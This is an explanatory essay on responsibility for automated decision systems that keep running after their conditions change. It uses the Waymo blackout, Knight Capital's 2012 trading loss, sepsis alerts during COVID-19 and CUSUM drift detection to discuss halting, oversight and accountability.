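# Responsibility for automated decisions that continue after conditions change

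## Automated decisions and the conditions they were built for

An automated decision process is software that repeatedly makes or triggers decisions without a person deciding each one. Banks use these processes to approve credit, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and welfare agencies use them to calculate payments. Some rely on machine learning and others on a few lines of fixed rules. Builders design and test each process for certain operating conditions, meaning the data it will receive, the place where it will act, the law it must apply, and the purpose it serves. These conditions may later change while the software keeps running unchanged.

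On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, an Alphabet company, had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally to request a confirmation check before going on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting for answers in streets that were already jammed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks also failed, which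 Waymo does not mention, so the backlog may not fully explain the delays. But on Waymo's account, the backlog could form without any malfunction, because the checks worked as intended and the company had not planned for so many at once.

Such cases raise three questions. Who is responsible when a process keeps deciding after its conditions have changed? Could the people in charge have foreseen that they would need to stop it? And does a later explanation, like the one Waymo posted after three days, make anyone answerable for the decisions, or does it only describe them? The first question is simpler for Waymo because it builds and runs its cars. Often these roles belong to different organisations. The provider builds a system or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The operator who watches the system day to day may not have chosen it or its settings.

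### Four kinds of change

Statisticians describe changes in data in terms of the inputs a process receives, x, and the outcome being predicted, y. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely an outcome is given a particular input. Multiplying them gives the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x). A predictive model is an estimate of P(y|x) based on past cases.

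A model's inputs can change while the relationship it learned between inputs and outcomes still holds. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call this covariate shift and give as examples a change in a hospital's mix of patients and a new way of collecting data. The model's estimates can then be poor for kinds of cases that may have been rare in its training data.

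Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the relation of inputs to outcomes. In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the same patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might, after 2020, count as COVID-19 pneumonia. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students know, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a model estimates.

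Someone has to infer drift in a disease from data, usually late, whereas a new statute has a text and a date on which it takes effect. If a parliament raises the income limit for a benefit from the first of the month, refusing some claimants becomes unlawful on that date, even though their earnings have not changed. Letting y stand for the lawful decision makes this a change in P(y|x), but hides the practical difference between a new rule and drift.

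Finally, the surroundings a process acts on can change even when each input looks familiar. Waymo's designers had provided for dark traffic signals, but the effect of pausing at one had changed. A car that waits on an open road delays a few drivers, while many cars waiting in gridlock add to the gridlock. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment pointing out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and that a design that treats every vehicle as independent may have trouble untangling them.

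In practice, these changes tend to occur together. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person in an old German silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. They returned 34 months later and tested the unchanged models with a phone that had not been on sale at the time of training, carried by someone whose recordings were not in the training data. Only 42 of the 95 location classes were still accessible. The models remained somewhat useful. Across 299 repeated trainings, all but the weakest 5% achieved a precision of at least 0.39, or 16.5 times chance. But in the first campaign, the usual test, which sets aside a random part of the original recordings, had overstated performance by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person, a gap that the usual test alone could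 not reveal.

### A worked example: the alarm

Suppose a hospital installs an alarm for a dangerous condition that one in ten of its patients has. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it goes off for 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it stays silent for 90 of every 100 who do not. Later, only one patient in fifty has the condition, but the software is unchanged.

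| Per 10,000 patients | Condition in 10% | Condition in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 160 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Cases missed | 200 | 40 |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

An alarm is eight times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition by eight. When those odds were 1 to 9, an alarm raised them to 8 to 9, a 47% chance. Now that they are 1 to 49, an alarm raises them to 8 to 49, a 14% chance. Nurses used to find that nearly half of alarms were for patients with the condition, and now they find that about one in seven are.

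The last row of the table shows that overall accuracy has risen slightly, because healthy patients are easier to classify and there are more of them. Alarms have fallen by a third, from 1,700 to 1,140, and the system misses fewer cases. A manager who received those three figures in a monthly report would conclude that the system was improving.

In the notation above, this is a change in P(y), the frequency of the outcome, while the signs of the condition stay the same. Statisticians call it label shift. It generally changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so it does not fit neatly under either of the two data changes. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the reverse case, an outbreak, in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before but a person with those symptoms is more likely to have it. The correction can be simple.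 *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that Bayes' rule, the calculation just done with the odds, is enough to adjust a model's predicted probabilities without building a new model. But someone has to be looking for the change and know the new frequency first. Statistical methods for detecting drift exist, but Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

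The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if, for example, the remaining cases are milder. With that caveat, the effect is ordinary. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* projects it for a blood-cancer model with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 93.9%. In the study group, where 48% had the cancer, 93% of positive results were correct. If 5% had it, as is typical of a general outpatient clinic for blood disorders, 43% of positive results would be correct. In the general population, at 1%, 13% would be.

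How people use the output determines whether such a fall makes the process wrong. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the brain, estimates that 40–50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. But it judges the burden manageable because an alert only moves a scan up the radiologist's queue. The same percentage of false alerts would be intolerable if an alert started treatment by itself.

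### What halting involves

To halt a process is to stop it from taking further decisions, including those already in the queue, and to leave it in a safe state. That is more than overruling it. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, keeps the two powers apart: people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. A nurse who dismisses one false alarm has done nothing about the next 979. (The duty is not yet in force for the main group of such systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has put it off to 2 December of that year.)

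Queued decisions need to be handled separately, because a program that has stopped producing orders may have left hundreds open elsewhere. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of the rules for algorithmic trading under the EU's 2014 markets directive, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel all of its orders or none.

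The state in which a process stops also matters. Software that scores loan applications can simply stop, but a robot arm holding a load over someone's head cannot safely do so. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and recommends that engineers approve exit states in advance and test them by withdrawing a machine's authorisation at random moments. When Waymo decided to pause its service, it directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. An instruction only to stop would have left the cars where they stood, which was the problem.

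The work still needs doing after a system is halted, so there has to be a fallback, such as an older system, a paper procedure or extra staff. Without one, stopping can do more harm than continuing. The alarm in the example now performs badly, but it still identifies 160 of the 200 patients who have the condition. Switching it off would spare the nurses 980 wasted visits, but it would also remove those 160 warnings, and the hospital would need another way to find the patients. Axios raises the same problem for robotaxis, hundreds of which could block roads if they froze during an earthquake, flood or fire. Whether to halt a system therefore depends on how it compares with whatever would replace it, and people often have to make that comparison quickly and with poor information.

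### The person who is supposed to notice

Organisations commonly deal with the danger of changed conditions by asking a person to monitor the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined that remedy in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper describes twelve assumptions as flawed, and the first is that systems "will operate within specific and predetermined conditions".

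The paper accepts designing for limited conditions. Carmakers assume temperatures in which people can live, and building every car for the extreme Arctic would be a waste. The mistake is to count on the conditions lasting. A self-driving car may depend on road markings that wear away or that somebody tampers with, and a human can make up for this only with enough time to react and a helpful interface. The paper adds that a system should have safeguards that keep it from working beyond its limits, because it is not enough for operators to know them.

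The second assumption on the list, that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person, may not hold. Even software that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have built in a way to defer. Formal authority to overrule a system also doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could change its classifications, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Explanations of a system's output are of limited help, since they mostly clarify routine decisions and may not show that a case lies outside what the model can handle.

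These examples are uneven evidence. Many come from press reports, and several concern systems that were defective from the start, rather than sound until their conditions changed. The paper establishes that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they do.

The paper also recommends practical measures, such as enough time for review and regular audits. The EDPS later used it as the starting point for a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist covers whether operators have "stop-the-line" authority, the power to pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. It also lists frequent human intervention as a sign that the design is deficient. Another item calls for the oversight arrangements to be reviewed when the system is updated, but that item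 would not prompt a review when only the conditions change, as in the alarm example, where the system is never updated.

### Senses of responsibility

The 2025 paper also warns that organisations can shift blame onto the person monitoring the system. It uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a technical system fails. To judge whether that has happened, we need to distinguish several meanings of "responsible". The hospital alarm can illustrate each one.

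- Causal responsibility: the fall in the condition's frequency, together with an alarm threshold that nobody adjusted, produced the extra false alarms.
- Responsibility of role: the head of clinical systems has the job of reviewing the alarm every quarter, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- Blame: she deserves it if she saw the new figures, understood them and put the review off for no good reason.
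- Legal liability: the hospital may have to compensate a patient for her mistake, although its directors knew nothing of it.
- Accountability: she has to explain her decision to the hospital's board, which can question her and remove her from the post.

Causation, blame and legal liability do not always occur together. The weather can cause a death but deserves no blame, and a company can be liable where no individual was at fault. Some philosophers argue that machines create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody can fairly be blamed.

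Accountability is the most easily diluted of the five. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complains that the word has come to mean little more than good government. He proposes a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal or actually follow, but Bovens argues that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

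Transparency alone does not meet this test, because publishing something does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. In its post about the blackout, for example, Waymo gives reasons and admits to delays, but the company chose what to include and addressed the post to the public at large. The post could become part of an accountability relationship if a regulator with power over the company's permits took it up and asked questions. Platte and colleagues similarly apply Bovens's scheme to their mine experiment. In their view, whoever deploys a model owes a reviewing forum evidence from tests under changed conditions.

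Bovens also notes that the responsible actor is hard to find because policies pass through many hands, and people often leave before their ideas take effect or before it becomes obvious that the ideas did not work well. An organisation's conduct is then frequently the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Automated processes are prone to this, since software preserves a decision long after the meeting that produced it. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account as a single body or by starting with the person at the top. It can also hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special cases such as a small cabinet. Finally, it can judge each individual by what he or she contributed, which is the most morally defensible approach but requires the most evidence about who knew what, and when.

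Accountability in this sense comes after the fact, when the actor explains what they did. Bovens observes that it still affects conduct beforehand, because people who expect to face a forum adjust what they do. An investigator may reconstruct an accurate and useful explanation of an automated decision a year later, but accountability can have influenced that decision only if somebody knew at the time that they would have to explain it.

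## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a Jersey City stockbroker, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that neither it nor its customers wanted. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time. The episode lasted 45 minutes, cost Knight more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

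The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated. Its order closing the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them.

### How the router repeated filled orders

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to exchanges and other venues as one or more smaller "child" orders. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and a router buys 100 at a time, it must keep count so that it stops after ten purchases. In Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, one function added up the shares already traded and signaled the code to stop once the parent order was full. The fault then developed in five steps.

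1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was full, and nobody retested it.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, which the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
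4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
5. On 1 August orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent out child orders continuously, however many shares Knight had already traded.

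Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades per order and almost 1,500 per second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others, because it had sold shares it didn't have. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

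Although one could call this just a botched installation, it is a case of changed conditions, because Power Peg had a working counter when Knight last used it and became dangerous only because of what Knight changed around it. The flag is the clearest example, since the same "yes" called for one response in 2003 and a different one in 2012, as the same benefit claim can before and after a change in the law. Unlike drift, these changes were Knight's own, and it could look up their dates.

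### What Knight could have known, and when

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a process kept running on the wrong data. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery plan, and when trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still generating automatic price quotes from that data. Knight responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible for that system, but Knight did not examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In the SEC's view, it had only guarded against a repeat of the exact problem.

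The second sign came on the day itself, when an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The emails named the router, SMARS, and the feature at fault, giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered them. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who knew that Knight had abandoned Power Peg in 2003 might also have been reassured to read that it was disabled.

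Even if such messages had been called alerts, people might still not have acted on them. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* describes a broker, Velocity, whose new surveillance system produced about 15.2 million alerts from July 2023. The firm closed nearly all of them without investigating. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, fined Velocity in October 2025.

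Senior staff did see the third sign, a large volume of positions building up as the market opened in the "33 Account", which Knight used to hold several kinds of position temporarily. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate they would have passed the limit in roughly one second. Nobody watching a screen could have enforced the limit, but people had most of the 45 minutes to respond to the breach.

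These signs would have been useful in different ways. The loss in 2011 was a reason to put general checks on every system that sent orders. The emails could have led a curious reader to this particular fault. The position in the 33 Account showed that something was badly wrong but not why, and staff did not need to know the cause to disconnect the router.

### Why nobody stopped it

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It did not display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart, and it did not send automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell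 where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's automatic controls did not help. The firm checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 customer orders were genuine and the fault came after that point. A price cap did carry over to child orders, but it did not cover orders that, like these, arrived before the opening and were intended for the opening auction. The router had no automatic halt, although Knight knew how to build one. The SEC mentions in a footnote that one of the firm's trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

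So the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected and kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, although undoing the latest change is often a reasonable first response to a software failure. The old software had been safe when orders arrived without the flag, but customers' orders were still arriving with it set, so the flag now activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

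Disconnecting the router, SMARS, would have interrupted business for customers whose orders were going through normally. SMARS alone accounted for at least 1% of trading in listed US shares. In hindsight, that interruption would have been trivial compared with a $460 million loss. But in the first few minutes, someone would have had to knowingly interrupt customers' trading because of a fault of unknown size, with unreliable figures and no written instructions. A procedure agreed in advance would have spared them that decision.

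A similar but much shorter malfunction occurred at Citadel on 3 June 2013. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action*, a server that Citadel used to route orders to CME's futures exchange failed and, for about one minute, resent orders that had already been filled. This affected the price of a major stock-index future, and the exchange fined Citadel $70,000. Duration was not the only difference between the two cases, since Knight's router was trading 154 stocks at once, but a fault that repeats automatically does more damage the longer it runs.

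Even a prompt halt would not have left Knight in a safe state, because cancelling open orders does not reverse trades already made. Assuming its unwanted positions grew at the average rate, Knight would still have held roughly $740 million of them if it had disconnected after five minutes, and it would have had to close them at whatever price the market offered.

### Who answered for it

The only respondent in the SEC's order was Knight Capital Americas LLC, the brokerage itself. It received a censure and a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had lost on the trades. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and either adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. The penalty went to the US Treasury, not to the traders who had received worse prices. Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013, three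 months before the order, so the people who bore the penalty were not exactly those who had owned the business when it neglected its controls.

The SEC did not name the technician who missed the eighth server in its order, and it treated the mistake as one a simple double-check could have caught. The order mentions Knight's chief executive because brokers' chief executives must certify every year that their controls comply with the rules. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a weaker statement, that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar mistake. The SEC accepted that the error was unintentional and that the chief executive had believed the controls complied. It counted the defective certificate as a violation by the firm.

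The order also finds that Knight violated the law "willfully", which in US securities law means only that the person knew what they were doing, whether or not they knew that it broke a rule. The finding therefore establishes Knight's legal liability but leaves open whether any individual deserved blame. Knight was accountable in Bovens's sense, because a body with power over the firm investigated its conduct, judged it and imposed consequences. But a settlement with the company reveals little about who inside it chose to leave Power Peg on the servers, or why.

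### Why the missing controls were the violation

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to be prepared, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone at Knight could have predicted this accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to the markets must have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must reject orders that would take the firm past a preset capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the broker must also keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

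Knight therefore violated the rule by lacking such controls. The SEC dated the violation from no later than 14 July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, more than a year before the accident. If the technician had updated all eight servers, Knight would have lost nothing on 1 August but would still have been breaking the rule.

A capital threshold works the same way whether the excess orders come from forgotten code, stale data or a typing error. So does a comparison of the orders leaving a router with those entering it, which the SEC gave as an example of a control Knight lacked. The firm needed to foresee only that its router might malfunction somehow. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in a press release that brokers must examine each component and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013). In its 2011 assessment, Knight mostly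 listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It concluded that it complied without considering what would happen if SMARS went wrong.

This approach still leaves some room for hindsight, because somebody has to decide afterwards what was "reasonably designed". Some of the precautions the SEC names, such as retesting Power Peg in 2005 or adding the 97 emails to the firm's monitoring, are easy to identify once one knows how the accident happened. Naming them may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. This objection applies much less to the capital threshold and the check for duplicate orders, since both were in the rule before the accident, and these two are enough to support the main finding.

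Enforcement is a weaker point. The rule applied whether or not an accident occurred, but Knight had been in breach for the preceding year without penalty. The SEC brought the case, its first under the rule, only after Knight's very public loss.

### What the rules now require

The US rule relies mainly on automatic checks that block an order before it leaves the firm if it would breach a limit. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC interpreted its general wording as requiring firms to plan for stopping a faulty system. It held that Knight should have told its technical staff clearly when to disconnect such a system from the market. Because the SEC gave this interpretation in a settled case, it carries less weight than an express rule or a contested judgment would.

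In EU law, the provision on cancelling orders in *Resilience of Trading Systems* is titled "Kill functionality". Under *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, a firm may combine switches with procedures instead of connecting one button to everything, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw the orders. The guidance also allows for gradual steps, because withdrawing every order at once could itself disrupt a market.

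Exchanges and other trading venues must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unexecuted orders, under rules that the UK regulator, the FCA, reproduces in its handbook. This lets someone outside the firm stop its trading while the firm's engineers are still looking for the cause.

In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued new guidance for national supervisors. It is not binding, but it deals with several of the weaknesses found at Knight. The full text, published by the Dutch regulator AFM, counts automatic order slicing as algorithmic trading, so it would cover a router like SMARS. Firms should retest an algorithm after any material change, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to a material change. They must have "hard blocks", which are limits on price, size and repeated execution that a trader cannot override alone or avoid by splitting an order. A firm that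 uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. According to the text, the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. The Act's stop-button requirement therefore does not apply to trading algorithms, and the duty to be able to stop them comes from financial law.

Recent US penalties mostly concern the same market access rule, and they are small. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine in 2026 for controls that had been deficient since 2021. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for reviewing how traders overrode "soft blocks", the kind a trader can dismiss. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* appears to describe the same case and adds that one price check for more expensive shares allowed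 a 5% deviation, although the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3%. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* reports that FINRA fined another broker $75,000 for lacking adequate controls since January 2018.

Another settlement involved an error similar to the one with Knight's flag. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a firm whose software was designed to pause unusually large customer orders unless they were routed internally. A coding error labelled one trading strategy as internal when it was sending orders to public exchanges. In January 2023, an order to sell 140,000 shares, nearly four times the stock's average daily volume, skipped the check, and the price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute. The fine was $70,000.

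European regulators have imposed at least one much larger penalty. In May 2024 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup Global Markets Europe €12.975 million for lacking effective limits and controls against erroneous orders in its algorithmic trading. *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (Markets Media, 2024) reports that the firm remained responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring to a sister company in London. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November the UK regulator told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls. It had found failures that left gaps in monitoring undetected and gave banks trading positions they never intended to take.

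## Sepsis alerts in 2020: a hospital that switched its system off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a system that was behaving strangely, whereas Knight's engineers had left their router connected while they looked for the fault. The hospital's system warned staff about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for the first signs.

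Michigan's alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Michigan set its inpatient alert to go off at a score of 6. By setting the threshold so low, the hospital accepted many false alarms to catch cases early.

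COVID-19 often causes fever, as do the bacterial infections that commonly lead to sepsis. After the virus arrived, a fever was therefore weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than before, an example of concept drift. But COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure, so an alert might correctly flag a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines around bacterial infections.

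### The decision at Michigan

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, that the model was producing "spurious" alerts, and that the committee governing the hospital's clinical AI took the model out of use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) adds that nurses had complained of too many alerts, and that the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee, told Piatek that the nurses had reported alert levels that "felt untenable".

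Singh also co-wrote both the letter and the study, so most of what is known about the decision comes from people close to it, who published their accounts 15 and 19 months later. Neither text reproduces a record made at the time.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues checked whether the nurses' complaints matched the number of alerts, and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily averages for some weeks, with percentages calculated from the study's counts.

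| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home, which would have raised the share of patients with an alert even if the virus had not affected the model. But that explains only part of the rise, because even if none of the patients who left had an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come to 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day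 came from patients who were sicker, or whose data resembled that of patients with sepsis.

Wong and colleagues could not separate those two explanations because they did not check whether the alerts were correct. They confirmed that the nurses' workload had risen, but not the letter's claim that the alerts were spurious. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals but changed in different directions at smaller ones, so a hospital could not have relied on its neighbours' experience.

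In the second week, the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any week of the previous two months. But the hospitals were emptying, so the number of alerts, 911 a day, stayed within the earlier range of 863 to 983, and anyone watching only that number would have missed the change at first.

### Detecting drift with a running total

One way to catch such a change early is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for monitoring factories. One odd day proves little, so the test adds up deviations over many days. Each day's reading, for example the share of patients with an alert, becomes z_t, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its normal level. (The standard deviation measures how much the reading usually varies from day to day.) A running total S starts at zero and changes daily:

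S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of unusually low readings cannot offset a later rise. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect.

Suppose the readings rise by 1.5 standard deviations and stay there. With k = 0.75, each day adds 0.75 to the total on average. Starting from zero, the total reaches 5.25 on the seventh day and passes a threshold of h = 5. With h = 3, the alarm comes on the fifth day, because the total only equals the threshold on the fourth. Real readings vary, so the alarm can come somewhat earlier or later.

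The lower threshold causes more false alarms. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives an average time between false alarms of about 9,000 days, or 25 years, for h = 5, and about 450 days, or 15 months, for h = 3. A hospital that tracked 50 such readings, for different models and wards, would get a false alarm about every nine days at the lower threshold, compared with one every six months at the higher threshold.

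Small shifts take much longer to find. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several universities simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in a performance measure, from 0.86 to 0.83. With h = 4 and k = 0.6, the test took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and gave a false alarm every 404 days. With h = 5 and k = 1, settings suited to a larger shift, it took 424 days to detect the fall.

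Experiments with medical models show the same trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026) applied the test to risk models for 16 diseases, in 48 runs at each threshold. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but roughly doubled the average lag. The test also missed ten of the 48 shifts instead of seven.

In 2020, the test would have raised an alarm at the end of the third week with either threshold. This calculation treats the eight weeks before the first case as normal and uses the weekly shares from the 24 hospitals, with k = 0.75. The total is 2.9 after the second week and 16.5 after the third. Michigan paused its alert during the fourth week, so a formal test would have been ahead of the nurses by a week at most. This comparison is rough because figures pooled from 24 hospitals fluctuate less than those of one hospital, and eight readings are not many for deciding what is normal. The FDA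 scientists list the need for a stable starting period as a limitation of the method.

### When outcomes are late, missing or misleading

A hospital can count alerts on the day they happen, but it can't tell whether they are still correct until it learns which patients developed the condition. If a model predicts death within 14 days, the hospital must wait that long to score any day's predictions, so the seven-day delay in the example becomes 21 days.

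Missing outcomes also delay detection because a reading based on fewer patients varies more. If staff record outcomes for only a quarter of patients, the standard deviation doubles, so a shift that was 1.5 standard deviations is now only 0.75. With k still at 0.75, the total no longer climbs steadily, and the average delay at h = 5 grows from about seven days to more than five weeks. Halving k would cut the delay to about 13 days, but false alarms would then come about once a year instead of once in 25 years.

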